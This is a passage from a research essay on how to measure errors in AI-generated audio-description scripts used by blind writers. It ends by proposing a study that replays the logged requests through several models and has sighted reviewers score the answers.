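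The disadvantage is that writers don't ask about details they have no reason to question. If a draft for the kitchen clip describes the woman filling a kettle and leaving the room, but doesn't mention that the burner is still on, a blind writer has little reason to ask about the burner, and the omission is unlikely to appear in the log. If the draft wrongly describes her pouring a cup of tea, the writer may ask what colour the cup is. The log then contains a question based on a false premise, but no direct check of whether she poured tea.

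Writers also use some of their questions to check the model's earlier statements. In one case, the draft script for the mug cake described the chocolate chips as optional. A participant asked where this information came from, and the chat cited line 43 of the script, the same text the participant was questioning. The participant then asked whether there was any text on screen, and the chat reported the words "CHOCOLATE CHIPS OPTIONAL". The draft was right, but the chat could have given the same first answer if the draft had been wrong. The tool sends the current script to the model with every request, so the model can repeat a mistake from the script instead of finding it.

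Repeating a request is a weak check too. Another participant twice asked for as much detail as possible about one scene. Both answers described a man with dark, curly hair, a white T-shirt and a sorrowful grimace. The same model produced both answers, with a setting that kept random variation low, so it could easily have made the same mistake twice.

*Misfitting With AI* (2024) reports that blind people also check descriptions by using their other senses, comparing several apps or devices, and choosing when to involve a sighted person. Comparing models seems to help. In the image study by Chen and colleagues, participants correctly identified seven false claims in the single descriptions and 63 in the combined versions, which drew on nine descriptions from three models. Part of the increase must come from there being more errors to find in nine descriptions than in one. Participants relied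 on disagreement between the descriptions for 94% of the claims they flagged in the combined versions, so they would probably miss an error that all three models made.

A careful writer who confirms five easy details adds five answers to the log. If all five are correct, the observed error rate falls, even though the draft is no more accurate than before.

### Replaying the requests through several models

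Researchers could keep the real requests and still compare models fairly by sending the same logged requests to each model after the sessions. Rios and colleagues have already shown that experts can compare AI systems by marking the errors in their scripts. A replay study would apply this approach to requests from real authoring:

1. Collect requests from many people and many clips, with their permission. Save the video, the timestamp, the current script and the earlier conversation with each request.
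2. Have a person rewrite follow-up questions so that they make sense on their own. "Describe its texture" might become "Describe the texture of the cake". Otherwise, every model would receive the original model's earlier answers, including its mistakes. Keep any false premises that came from the user.
3. Send each request to every model with the same instructions, and record the model versions and video settings. Also ask each model to draft a complete script for each clip, since a draft can contain errors that nobody asked about.
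4. Have sighted reviewers score the answers with the same precautions as for corrected descriptions: required details listed in advance, models' names hidden and part of the sample scored twice. They record false statements, omissions and refusals separately. They also mark requests that the video cannot answer, for which the correct response is to say so.
5. Ask blind describers which false statements and omissions would matter most to an audience. They don't need to see the video to judge this once the reviewers have established the facts.
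6. Compare the models request by request, and calculate the uncertainty in a way that keeps answers about the same clip together. Report results for the chat answers and the draft scripts separately.

Testing every model on the same requests can reduce the number needed. Suppose one model is wrong on 6% of requests and another on 12%, and the second model also fails on half of the requests that the first gets wrong. About 260 independent requests, shared by both models, would then be enough to detect the difference, compared with 353 per model if each had its own set. The number would be higher if many requests came from the same few clips.

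This is a realistic amount of work. The diary study collected more than twice as many questions from 20 people in two weeks. With two models, reviewers would check 520 chat answers, which would take one person about 17 hours at two minutes each. Each additional model would add almost nine hours. Writing the lists of required details and checking the draft scripts would take longer, but reviewers could reuse the lists for new models.

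A replay cannot show what the writer would have asked next if the first answer had been different, or whether they would have believed a false answer. To find out how many errors reach an audience, researchers would still have to run live sessions and check the finished scripts against the video.
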